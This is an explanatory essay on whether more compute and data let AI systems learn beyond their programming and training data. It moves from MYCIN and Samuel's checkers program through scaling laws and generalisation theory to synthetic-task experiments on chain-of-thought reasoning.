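# Do more computing power and data let AI systems learn beyond their programming and their training?

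## What "beyond programming" and "beyond training" mean

Engineers build artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two main ways. In explicit programming, people write the rules that turn an input into an output. In machine learning, people write a procedure that adjusts numbers inside a program until its outputs fit a set of examples, and those numbers then determine what the program does. Today's chatbots and image generators use machine learning. The largest required vast amounts of data and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

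People often say that AI systems learn "beyond their programming" or beyond their training. This combines three claims: that nobody programmed the behaviour, that the behaviour goes beyond the training data, and that computing power and data brought this about. Any of these can be true of a system while the others are false. Knowing which are true helps us predict what AI will be able to do and whether its good behaviour in familiar situations will carry over to unfamiliar ones.

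### Programs written rule by rule

MYCIN is an almost pure example of explicit programming. Researchers at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts, a store of if-then rules and an "inference engine" that links them into a chain of reasoning. Specialists in infectious disease and clinical pharmacology stated the rules at meetings. Edward Shortliffe, then a student, put the rules into a working prototype so that the specialists could see what followed from them.

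Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives one rule roughly as follows: if an organism's identity is uncertain and it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic, then there is strongly suggestive evidence that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. People also supplied the strength of the inference, 0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. MYCIN originally had 200 such rules, and almost 500 by 1978. When it could not establish whether a rule's conditions held, it ignored the rule.

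IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, was a much more powerful machine of a similar kind. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute its success to several things, including a special search chip, massively parallel hardware and a complex evaluation function, a formula that scores how good a chess position is. The designers set out to encode the criteria in chess books and to add more for every known weakness of computer play. The machine then applied the formula while searching about 200 million positions a second. Nearly all of this computing power went into applying criteria that people had chosen.

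Even in this tradition, people did not set everything by hand. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program* describes 1988 software for tuning Deep Blue's predecessor, which evaluated a chess position as a weighted sum of its features. People wrote the features, and the software fitted the weights by least squares, a standard statistical method that minimizes the sum of squared errors.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

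Deep Blue went beyond its builders in one sense, because it played better chess than they did, but that is not enough to show that it went beyond its programming. Ada Lovelace had given the reason in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". On her account, people have to supply the method, but they don't need to know the answers beforehand. The engine could solve a formula that nobody had ever worked out, provided that somebody knew the series of operations.

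In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied partly that machines often surprised him. He attributed the view that they cannot surprise us to the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also described a small program he had on the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-figure number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one. If a short hand-written program that learns nothing can be this hard to predict, surprise at an AI system's output is poor evidence that the system has gone beyond its programming.

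His better reply comes later in the paper, where he proposes writing a simple program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He expected some readers to find the idea of a learning machine paradoxical, because the rules by which a machine operates describe all its possible reactions and so cannot change. He answered that those rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes lesser rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". He added that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace's remark therefore still holds for the learning procedure, which somebody has to know how to write, but not for what the procedure produces.

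### What Samuel wrote and what his program learned

In 1959, Arthur Samuel of IBM reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program. His account is detailed enough to distinguish what he programmed from what the computer learned.

Samuel programmed the rules of checkers into the machine. He also wrote the look-ahead, which normally explored at least three moves and continued while captures were pending, and the minimax procedure, which works back from the resulting positions, assuming the opponent always picks the reply worst for the machine. He drew up a list of 38 measurable features of a position, such as mobility, control of the centre and gaps between pieces. He fixed one further term by hand, which counted having more pieces than the opponent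 as good. He regarded that term as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the task. If its sign had been reversed, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

Play determined which 16 of the 38 features the formula used at a given time, whether each counted for or against a position, and how heavily. One copy of the program, Alpha, revised its formula after each move, while another, Beta, kept the same formula for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta switched to Alpha's formula. To revise its formula, Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the features that had counted in the position's favour should have had more weight, and those that had counted against it less. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, a later paper on chess programs, calls this work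 the precursor of modern machine learning in games.

The first 28 games were erratic, and the program replaced 29 features. Fairly good amateurs who played it partway through found it tricky but beatable. After 42 games of a steadier second series, the program gave the most weight to a feature that combined mobility with control of the centre. Samuel had put that feature on the list, but he had not decided that it mattered most.

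Samuel acknowledged that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. He also left some concepts that expert players seemed to use off the list of features, because he could not define them. His 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a greatly improved program that still could not outplay checker masters.

In the introduction to his 1959 paper, Samuel wrote that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". Popular accounts such as HackerNoon's *Machines that play checkers* say that he defined machine learning in 1959 as the study of how to let computers learn "without being explicitly programmed", but that phrase is not in the paper, and the remark in the introduction is the closest to it. Samuel's "much of" is accurate, whereas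 "without" is wrong because he did a great deal of explicit programming before his program could learn.

### One training step

Modern training repeats a cleaner version of Alpha's revision an enormous number of times. A model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, is enough to show the arithmetic. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. This model predicts *y* from *x* by computing *ax* + *b*. The examples come from the curve *y* = *x*², and both weights start at zero.

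1. Prediction: the training program feeds in *x* = 3, and the model outputs 0. The right answer is 9.
2. Loss: this is a number for how wrong the prediction is. With squared error it is 9² = 81.
3. Adjustment: the training program calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Here it would fall at a rate of 54 per unit of *a* and 18 per unit of *b*. The program moves each weight by a thousandth of that rate, which gives *a* = 0.054 and *b* = 0.018. The prediction for *x* = 3 is now 0.18, and the loss is down to 77.8.

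Training then repeats these steps on the next example. A large language model is trained the same way, but with billions of weights. It predicts a probability for every possible next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually followed, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10% and about 1.6 for 20%. Nobody writes down a rule of French grammar or a fact about chemistry for the model to apply. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use, but the model can still pick up a task from material in its input, which researchers call in-context learning.

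People still write quite a lot. They design the architecture, which is the arrangement of arithmetic operations that use the weights. They choose the objective, which is either a loss or, in reinforcement learning, the conditions for a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries outputs, and those that earn reward become more likely. People also decide which data to collect, what to filter out and in what proportions to mix the rest, and they write the training procedure. Finally, they build a harness, the software that feeds the finished model inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Most of these have a counterpart in Samuel's program, where the fixed term for extra pieces took the place of the objective.

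Large neural networks have no counterpart to Samuel's hand-made list of features. Each weight in his program belonged to a named feature, such as mobility, so he could read off what the program had learned, whereas the weights in a large neural network have no such labels. Today's systems descend from an approach Samuel set aside, in which randomly connected networks would acquire behaviour through reward and punishment. He thought it should lead to general-purpose learning machines but was a long way from practical use. His own method worked at once but required reprogramming for every new application.

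### Kinds of novelty

So nobody wrote a trained model's behaviour the way physicians and engineers wrote MYCIN's rules. This follows from how models are trained, and it applies to both the number 0.054 above and a chatbot's essay. Whether the behaviour goes beyond the training data is a separate question, and answering it requires some account of what the data covers.

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the training data was drawn, and how often each occurs. Frequency matters because a case that appears once in a billion examples is, for most purposes, effectively missing. Cases that are absent from the distribution or very rare in it are out-of-distribution. Turing wrote that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, which illustrates what goes wrong when a learner draws conclusions from too small a region.

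New cases can differ from the training data by a little or a lot. Suppose someone trains a model on addition problems of up to three digits, all from one publisher's schoolbooks. The table lists kinds of new cases, from most to least similar to the training data.

| Kind of novelty | Example |
|---|---|
| New instance | 482 + 317, which happens not to be in the books |
| New source | The same sort of sum in a shopkeeper's handwriting |
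| New combination of known parts | One number in digits and the other in words, where the books contain both forms but never mix them |
| Greater length or difficulty | The sum of two twelve-digit numbers |
| New rule | Addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, with the rule explained only in the question |
| New knowledge | A proof about whole numbers that no mathematician has found |

Generalisation means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data, so success at any row counts. Extrapolation is a narrower term for generalisation to out-of-distribution cases, so success at the first row does not qualify. The order of the rows is only rough, since a model that can add twelve-digit numbers might still fail on very bad handwriting. Distance also depends on what the model has learned. If its weights implement column-by-column addition with carrying, a twelve-digit sum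 only takes more steps of the same procedure, but if they amount to a table of remembered answers, the model has no way to work out the answer.

### A straight line through a curve

The two-weight model shows how much that last point matters. Suppose its training examples lie evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 10. If the steps shrink as training goes on, the weights settle at the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of *x* and *x*² divided by the variance of *x*, which is 83.3 / 8.33 = 10. The line must pass through the point of averages, (5, 33.3), so its intercept is 33.3 − 50 = −16.7. The trained model is therefore 10*x* − 16.7.

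Two other learners have the same data. One stores every example and answers a new question with the *y* of the nearest stored *x*. The other fits a quadratic, *ax*² + *bx* + *c*.

| *x* | True value | Best line | Nearest stored example | Fitted quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 33.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 225 | 133.3 | 100 | 225 |
| 20 | 400 | 183.3 | 100 | 400 |

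Between 0 and 10 the line is never wrong by more than 16.7, but at *x* = 20 it is wrong by about 217. More examples from the same range do not help, because 10*x* − 16.7 is already the best straight line for that range. With enough examples, the learner that stores them has almost no error inside the range, but its answer at *x* = 20 is still 100, which is wrong by 300. On a test limited to the range from 0 to 10, it would score about as well as the quadratic.

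The quadratic learner needs only three exact examples, say (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which force *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0, and it is then right everywhere. It has a better inductive bias than the other learners, meaning better assumptions for preferring one rule over others that fit the same data. Its bias is better only because the true curve happens to match it. If the curve had followed *x*² up to 10 and then gone flat, the quadratic learner would have been badly wrong at 20, the learner that stores examples would have been right, and nothing in the data would have shown which to trust. A person chose the quadratic in this example, but in a large neural network the inductive bias arises from the architecture and the training procedure together. Nobody can read it off as a formula, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a network behaves outside its data.

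Collecting more data would reduce the error at *x* = 20 if the new data extended that far. With examples from 0 to 20, the best line becomes 20*x* − 66.7, and the error at 20 drops from 217 to 67. But then *x* = 20 is no longer out-of-distribution. "More data" can mean more examples from the same range or examples from a wider range, and a bigger collection of text or images usually includes both. A model trained on it may succeed at more tasks because it extrapolates better, or because fewer tasks lie outside its data.

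### Why the training data has to be known

Suppose a model correctly adds two twelve-digit numbers. If its training data stopped at three-digit numbers, the model has extrapolated to longer numbers. If the data held a million twelve-digit sums but not this one, the model has handled a new instance of a familiar kind of problem. If the data included this exact sum, the model may only have reproduced the answer. The output is the same in all three cases, so nobody can establish from the output alone whether the model went beyond its training data.

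This is a serious obstacle for the largest models, because the companies that train them mostly keep the data secret. Even with access to the data, researchers can miss test questions that got into it (a problem called contamination), because a search for the exact words won't find a paraphrase or translation. They can avoid these problems by training small models on data they made themselves, though small models may not behave like large ones. They can also write new questions after the data collection has ended. This rules out exact copies, but the data may still contain similar questions.

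Testing whether more computing power or data lets AI systems learn beyond their programming and training also requires changing the amount of either while holding the architecture, objective, data mix and harness fixed. Successive commercial models usually differ in several of these at once, so an improvement from one to the next does not show what caused it.

Samuel faced a similar issue. Besides the program that adjusted weights, he built one that learned by rote, storing positions from past play along with their scores. With some 53,000 positions on tape, it played a very good opening, but its middle game had not improved much, and he estimated that a real improvement would take at least 20 times as many positions. More data would have helped the rote learner, but the program that adjusted weights soon played a good middle game with a small, fixed amount of memory. Its openings were weak,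 though, and after 28 games it still could not win a certain ending with two kings against one.

Researchers have made the controlled comparison in modern networks most thoroughly for loss, and they found regularities, known as scaling laws, that relate loss to compute and data. They usually measure loss on new instances, meaning fresh samples from the same distribution as the training data.

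## What more computing power and data buy, and what theory guarantees

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet, a neural network that won that year's ImageNet contest in recognising objects in photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Its estimates for later language models are about 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). That is a billionfold rise in 13 years, or roughly fivefold a year. Companies rarely publish these figures for their largest models, so outsiders estimate them from the hardware and the length of training, and the estimates could easily be off by a factor of two.

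Training data grew too. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. Language models learn from text, which developers count in tokens (short words or parts of longer ones). GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion five years later.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew on this kind of growth in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* to argue that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". By general methods he meant search and learning. He wrote that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their methods. This helps at first and pleases the researchers, but progress then stalls, and a cruder method that can use ever cheaper computing power overtakes theirs. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

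Go is a better example than chess, because Deep Blue's enormous search applied criteria that people had taken from chess books. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random play. After three days of playing itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had learned partly from human games and beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton that people had designed an important assumption into the networks behind the successes in vision. AlexNet, one of these networks, applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately that a cat in the left corner looks like a cat in the right corner. Brooks's point limits Sutton's claim without refuting it, since this assumption kept helping as computing power grew, while hand-written descriptions of cats did not. Sutton's claim is also about which methods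 perform best, and a method can outperform others by covering more cases without extrapolating any better.

### The scaling law, term by term

Work from 2017 onwards found that the loss of language models falls smoothly as they get more weights, more data and more compute. The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 44 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

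*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

- *L* is the average loss per token.
- *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. Text is partly unpredictable, and no model can know which name will follow "Dear".
- *A*/*N*^α is the cost of having only *N* weights. It shrinks as the model grows, and α sets how fast.
- *B*/*D*^β is the cost of having trained on only *D* tokens, and β sets how fast it shrinks.

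Their fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The table applies these constants to two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and to enlarged versions of Chinchilla. The terms are rounded, so the sums can be off by a thousandth.

| Weights | Tokens | Floor | Cost of limited weights | Cost of limited data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.690 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
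| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.163 | 1.891 |
| 70 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 1.859 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.690 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.814 |

Training takes about six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, Gopher and Chinchilla used similar amounts of compute. Chinchilla reached a lower loss because Gopher had too many weights for its data. Hoffmann's team concluded that developers should increase weights and tokens in proportion, at about 20 tokens per weight.

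Training a model with ten times the weights on ten times the tokens takes a hundred times the compute, or nearly three years of growth at the recent rate. The loss falls from about 1.94 to about 1.81, which means the model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the token that actually comes next rises from 14.4% to 16.3%. The loss is an average over every token, including the many that are easy or nearly impossible to predict, and a small change in it can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

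### How far to trust the fit

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to replicate the formula, using data they recovered from a chart in the DeepMind paper. The published constants fitted that data badly, and error margins as narrow as the published ones would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82, with *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. It predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for a model with ten times as many weights and training tokens.

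The old and new constants give similar predictions near the models that DeepMind trained, but conflicting ones further out. Another tenfold increase in both lowers the original formula's prediction to 1.75, which is below the corrected formula's floor. A scaling law is a curve fitted to a limited range, and outside that range it has the same weakness as the line and the quadratic in the previous section.

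*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests how errors in counting a model's weights affect DeepMind's scaling law. The counts DeepMind reported differed from a standard calculation based on each model's design by up to 15.2%. Refitting the law with either set of counts made no meaningful difference, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per weight. The researchers then deliberately altered the counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor left α almost unchanged. Adding or subtracting a constant changed it much more, because 40 million weights are nearly all of the smallest model but a tiny fraction of the largest. Constants up to that size produced values of α from 0.20 to 0.48. At those two extremes, tenfold more weights would reduce the part of the loss due to limited weights by 37% and 67% respectively. Such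 mistakes are easy to make because researchers differ on whether to count the weights that translate tokens into numbers. This difference partly explains why DeepMind's law disagreed with an earlier one from OpenAI.

### When data runs short

DeepMind's formula assumes that every training token is new. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) shows where the formula fails. With only one training token, it predicts a loss above 400, although a model that guessed evenly among 32,000 possible tokens would have a loss of 10.4. The formula also assumes that adding weights always helps, but a large model trained on little data can overfit, meaning it fits accidents of its training examples and gets worse on new ones.

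Their replacement is

*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *cN*^γ/*D*^δ

Here *L*₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, *D* counts different examples, and *T* counts all the examples the model has seen, including repeats. The parts of *h* represent too few weights, too little training and overfitting. When *h* is small, the formula behaves much like DeepMind's, and when *h* is huge, the loss levels off at *L*₀. The overfitting part grows with the number of weights and shrinks only as *D* grows, so for any fixed collection of examples, increasing a model's weights beyond a certain number makes it do worse, however long it trains. In an experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that number was around 250,000.

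Bryant and Liu tested the formula on their own experiments with images, fluid flow and children's stories, and on five published sets of language-model runs. They fitted it to part of each set, then used it to predict the runs with the most compute or the most data. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests. The formula has eight adjustable constants, compared with five in DeepMind's, so it has more freedom to fit the data, but predicting runs left out of the fit is a fair check for overfitting.

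In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was nearly as good as training on fresh text, but the benefit faded with further repetition. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the supply of usable public human text was about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), and that developers would probably use it all between 2026 and 2032.

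Developers can also have models write training data, and earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of the tokens for Qwen3. Whether this adds anything depends on what checks the output. The straight-line model from the previous section, 10*x* − 16.7, gives 183.3 at *x* = 20, where the correct value is 400. Training it on a million of its own examples around *x* = 20 would leave that error in place. Training it on the same examples after a calculator had replaced each answer with the square of *x* would correct it.

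Training on unchecked data can also narrow what a model knows. Suppose a learner copies the frequencies in its data, and some case makes up one in a thousand examples. A sample of a thousand misses that case 37% of the time, and a learner trained on a sample without it will never produce it for its successors. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, found this loss of rare cases in language models trained on the output of their predecessors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human data and add the generated data to it. Checked data is more promising. AlphaGo Zero produced all its own training games, but the rules of Go determined who had won each one.

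### What the loss leaves out

All these formulas describe loss on new text that resembles the training text. Hoffmann's team used the loss recorded during training, which was valid because no text repeated, so every batch was new to the model. Bryant and Liu state that a fit holds only for one family of architectures, one training distribution and one training recipe.

Rare cases hardly affect the average either. If one token in a million belongs to a twelve-digit sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 10 (hopeless) to 0 (perfect), its average loss falls by 0.00001, which is too little to notice on a chart. A scaling law can therefore be accurate to the second decimal place without showing whether the model can add long numbers. Predicting that would require a theory of cases that differ from the training data, and there are two well-known results.

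### No free lunch

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996. He showed that if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well, on average, on cases they haven't seen.

A lamp with three switches shows why. The switches have eight settings, and a learner has seen whether the lamp is on for six of them. Four rules fit what it has seen, because the lamp could be on or off at each of the other two settings. If the learner predicts "on" for one and "off" for the other, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth, so the average is one out of two. Any other pair of predictions has the same average, and so does tossing a coin. If the learner sees a seventh setting, it has only one left to guess, but its chance of guessing right is still a half, and extra computing power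 does not change that.

Proving that a system will extrapolate requires an assumption about the world and a learner whose inductive bias matches that assumption. A lot of data and compute is not enough on its own.

The theorem does not show that extrapolation is unlikely in practice, because it covers every possible rule, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. With 20 switches there are about a million settings and 2 to the power of a million rules. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of those rules can be described in 1,000 bits or less, a vanishingly small share, and nearly all the rest are patternless lists of ons and offs. Arithmetic, grammar and the laws of physics have short descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data mostly comes from this simple minority and that neural networks favour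 it too. They found that even language models with random, untrained weights tend to produce simple sequences. If that is right, the theorem is not much of an obstacle to AI in general. But there are many simple rules, and a network can still learn the wrong one, as the quadratic learner would have done if the curve had gone flat after 10.

### A bound for shifted data

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, give a guarantee for a system that trains on one distribution (the source) and works on another (the target). It applies to classifiers, which sort cases into two classes:

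target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + λ

Take a spam filter that trains on email and then has to sort text messages. Suppose its error on email is 2%.

The distance is based on how often two filters disagree on emails and how often they disagree on text messages. It is the largest difference between those two rates among all pairs of filters the developer's method could have produced. If the pair with the largest difference disagrees on 5% of emails and 20% of text messages, the distance is 15 percentage points.

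The last part, λ, measures how much the two tasks themselves conflict. It is the lowest combined error that any single filter can achieve on both. If the best such filter gets 1% of emails and 2% of text messages wrong, λ is 3 points. The trained filter's error on text messages is then at most 2 + 15 + 3 = 20%.

More email, or more computing power to learn from it, lowers only the 2%. Adding text messages to the training data brings the distributions closer and reduces the 15 points. Neither reduces λ. If a notice about a missed parcel is usually genuine in email and usually fraudulent in a text message, a filter that cannot distinguish the two media has to be wrong about one of them. Measuring λ requires correctly labelled text messages, which the developer may not have.

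The bound is an upper limit on the error, so a high value does not mean that the system will fail. For large neural networks, the bound is often too high to be useful. In the previous section, the learner that stored examples and the one that fitted a quadratic agreed almost perfectly between 0 and 10 and then diverged. The distance is 100 points for any method flexible enough to produce two classifiers that agree on every source case and disagree on every target case, so the bound guarantees only that the error will be at most 100%.

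This happens because the bound has to cover every classifier the method could have produced. Training produces only one of them, and it may well be the one that works. Inductive bias determines which one training tends to produce, and the bound does not account for it.

### Three routes to a longer reach

Both results leave open the possibility that more computing power and data extend what AI systems can do. This could happen in three ways, which have different consequences for the claim that AI learns beyond its training.

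One benefit of more data is wider coverage. Between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Alibaba doubled its training text from 18 trillion to 36 trillion tokens and increased the number of supported languages from 29 to 119. A Qwen3 model that answers in one of the added languages may be doing something its predecessor could not, but that language is now in its training data. In Ben-David's terms, the distance between the training data and the task has shrunk. The user gets a more capable system whether it has learned to go beyond its training data or has only been trained on more of it, but the difference appears when someone asks for something that the larger collection still lacks.

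Scale could also lead training to more general internal rules. A table of remembered sums for every pair of numbers between 0 and 999 needs a million entries. Column addition needs only 200 small facts (two digits, with or without a carry) and a way to repeat them. A model can lower its loss on a few hundred examples by remembering each one, but for a million examples the rule takes up far less of its capacity, and it also works for longer numbers. Adding weights makes the rule less necessary, because a bigger model has room for a bigger table. This argument therefore supports more varied data over bigger models. Even then, a rule would save capacity, but training might not find it.

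The remaining route is to learn or search at run time. Deep Blue used search to choose moves in many positions that nobody had analysed. A language model can learn a new rule from an explanation in its input, or get further on a problem by writing out intermediate steps than by answering in one go. The training data needs to contain the method for working out the answer, but it doesn't need to contain the answer itself. This comes closest to what people mean by going beyond training, although the method still came from training.

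### How much progress scale explains

AI systems improve because of better methods as well as more compute, and researchers have tried to separate the two. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, used more than 200 measurements from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in compute contributed even more to progress. Halving every eight months gives a reduction of about 90,000-fold over 11 years. But the 90% confidence interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the reduction would be only 64-fold.

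Estimates based on test scores vary even more. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, it falls 2.8-fold each year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a sixtyfold yearly fall for models catching up with an earlier level of ability. A commenter found it believable that the cost of reaching a given score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, though perhaps slightly less. But the commenter thought this overstated the progress in algorithms.

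The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks overall ability by combining scores from many tests into one scale. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among other models. Reasoning models are language models that have learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

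The comparison is partly between time periods, because Epoch AI counted every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model and drew the slower trend from models released before then. Anything else that improved in 2025 and 2026 therefore also adds to the 14. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That date is probably uncertain by some months, but it is a reason not to attribute all of the faster growth to reasoning.

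Pairs of closely related models provide a cleaner test. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) describes OpenAI's o1 as built on GPT-4o. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129, and o1 scored 143 a month later. V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scored 133. R1, a reasoning model built on the same foundation and released in January 2025, scored 140. Both gains came with little or no change in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

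Compute is still part of the explanation. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1, and *What's going on with AI progress and trends* guesses that this accounts for most of the improvement between them. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer because they write more. The pairs show that the scaling law for pretraining loss describes only part of what more compute does.

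### OpenAI's record of its own loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published a direct measurement of that part. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the log-perplexity, or average loss per token, of OpenAI's base models (models with pretraining but no further training) since 2022. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model about 0.76. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. These losses can't be compared with Chinchilla's, which are much higher, because the text and the tokens are different.

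Pretraining loss fell very unevenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the base models had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart.

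Over the same period, the finished models improved greatly, from a score of 126 on Epoch AI's index for GPT-4 to 153 for GPT-5.2. Epoch AI also found major gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the tests people cared about at the time, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If the loss series is sound, most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from what it did after pretraining and from the computing its models did while answering. Pachocki notes that writing out intermediate steps greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

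One doubt about the series, reported by thezvi, is that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, which came with GPT-4o. If a new scheme covers the same code with 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more of the content, and an equally good model goes from a loss of 0.91 to 1.01. This could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the scheme changed again. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The test sample is also small. A larger share of code in the training data would also lower the loss on code without making a model better at everything else.

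Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 base model on the same sample with the same tokens and reported 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So two companies can at least compare results when they use the same test.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the work. The series plots loss against release date, so it cannot separate the effects of research from those of compute. Pachocki believes that lower loss is the main source of new abilities. He reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the company moved to the model with a loss of 0.76, though he adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. As thezvi objects, everything else about the models was improving too.

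If loss on OpenAI's code drove ability closely, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should have made the best scores on Epoch AI's index rise faster. But from February to June 2026, each new record stayed within two points of the straight-line trend that began in 2024. This is weak evidence against a close link, because one of the four records belonged to Anthropic rather than OpenAI and the index's points have no natural unit. Even a perfect link would not show why the loss fell, since both wider coverage of the world's code and better general rules about how programs work would lower it. To tell these apart, researchers need to know exactly what a model trained on.

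## Small models trained on data the experimenters made

Researchers know exactly what a model trained on if they make the data themselves. They invent a small task, write a program that generates examples, hold back some kinds of examples for testing, and train a model on the rest. Every test case is then new in a way the researchers chose. They can also change one thing at a time, such as the number of weights or the variety of the examples.

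### Operations on letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a setup of this kind, called DataAlchemy, to test chain-of-thought reasoning. In such reasoning, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each question is a short string of letters followed by a list of operations. The main operations are a rotation, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet (APPL becomes NCCY), and a shift, which moves the first letter to the end (APPL becomes PPLA). For APPL with a rotation and then a shift, the training example gives the intermediate string NCCY, the remaining operation, and the answer CCYN.

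The team trained models on some pairs of operations and tested them on others. In a separate experiment, they trained models on four-letter strings and tested them on strings of other lengths. In the table, a response is correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

| What changed between training and test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| A new pair of familiar operations | 0.01% |
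| A pair with one operation that training never included | 0% |
| A pair made only of an operation that training never included | 0% |
| Strings of 2, 3, 5 or 6 letters instead of 4 | 0% |

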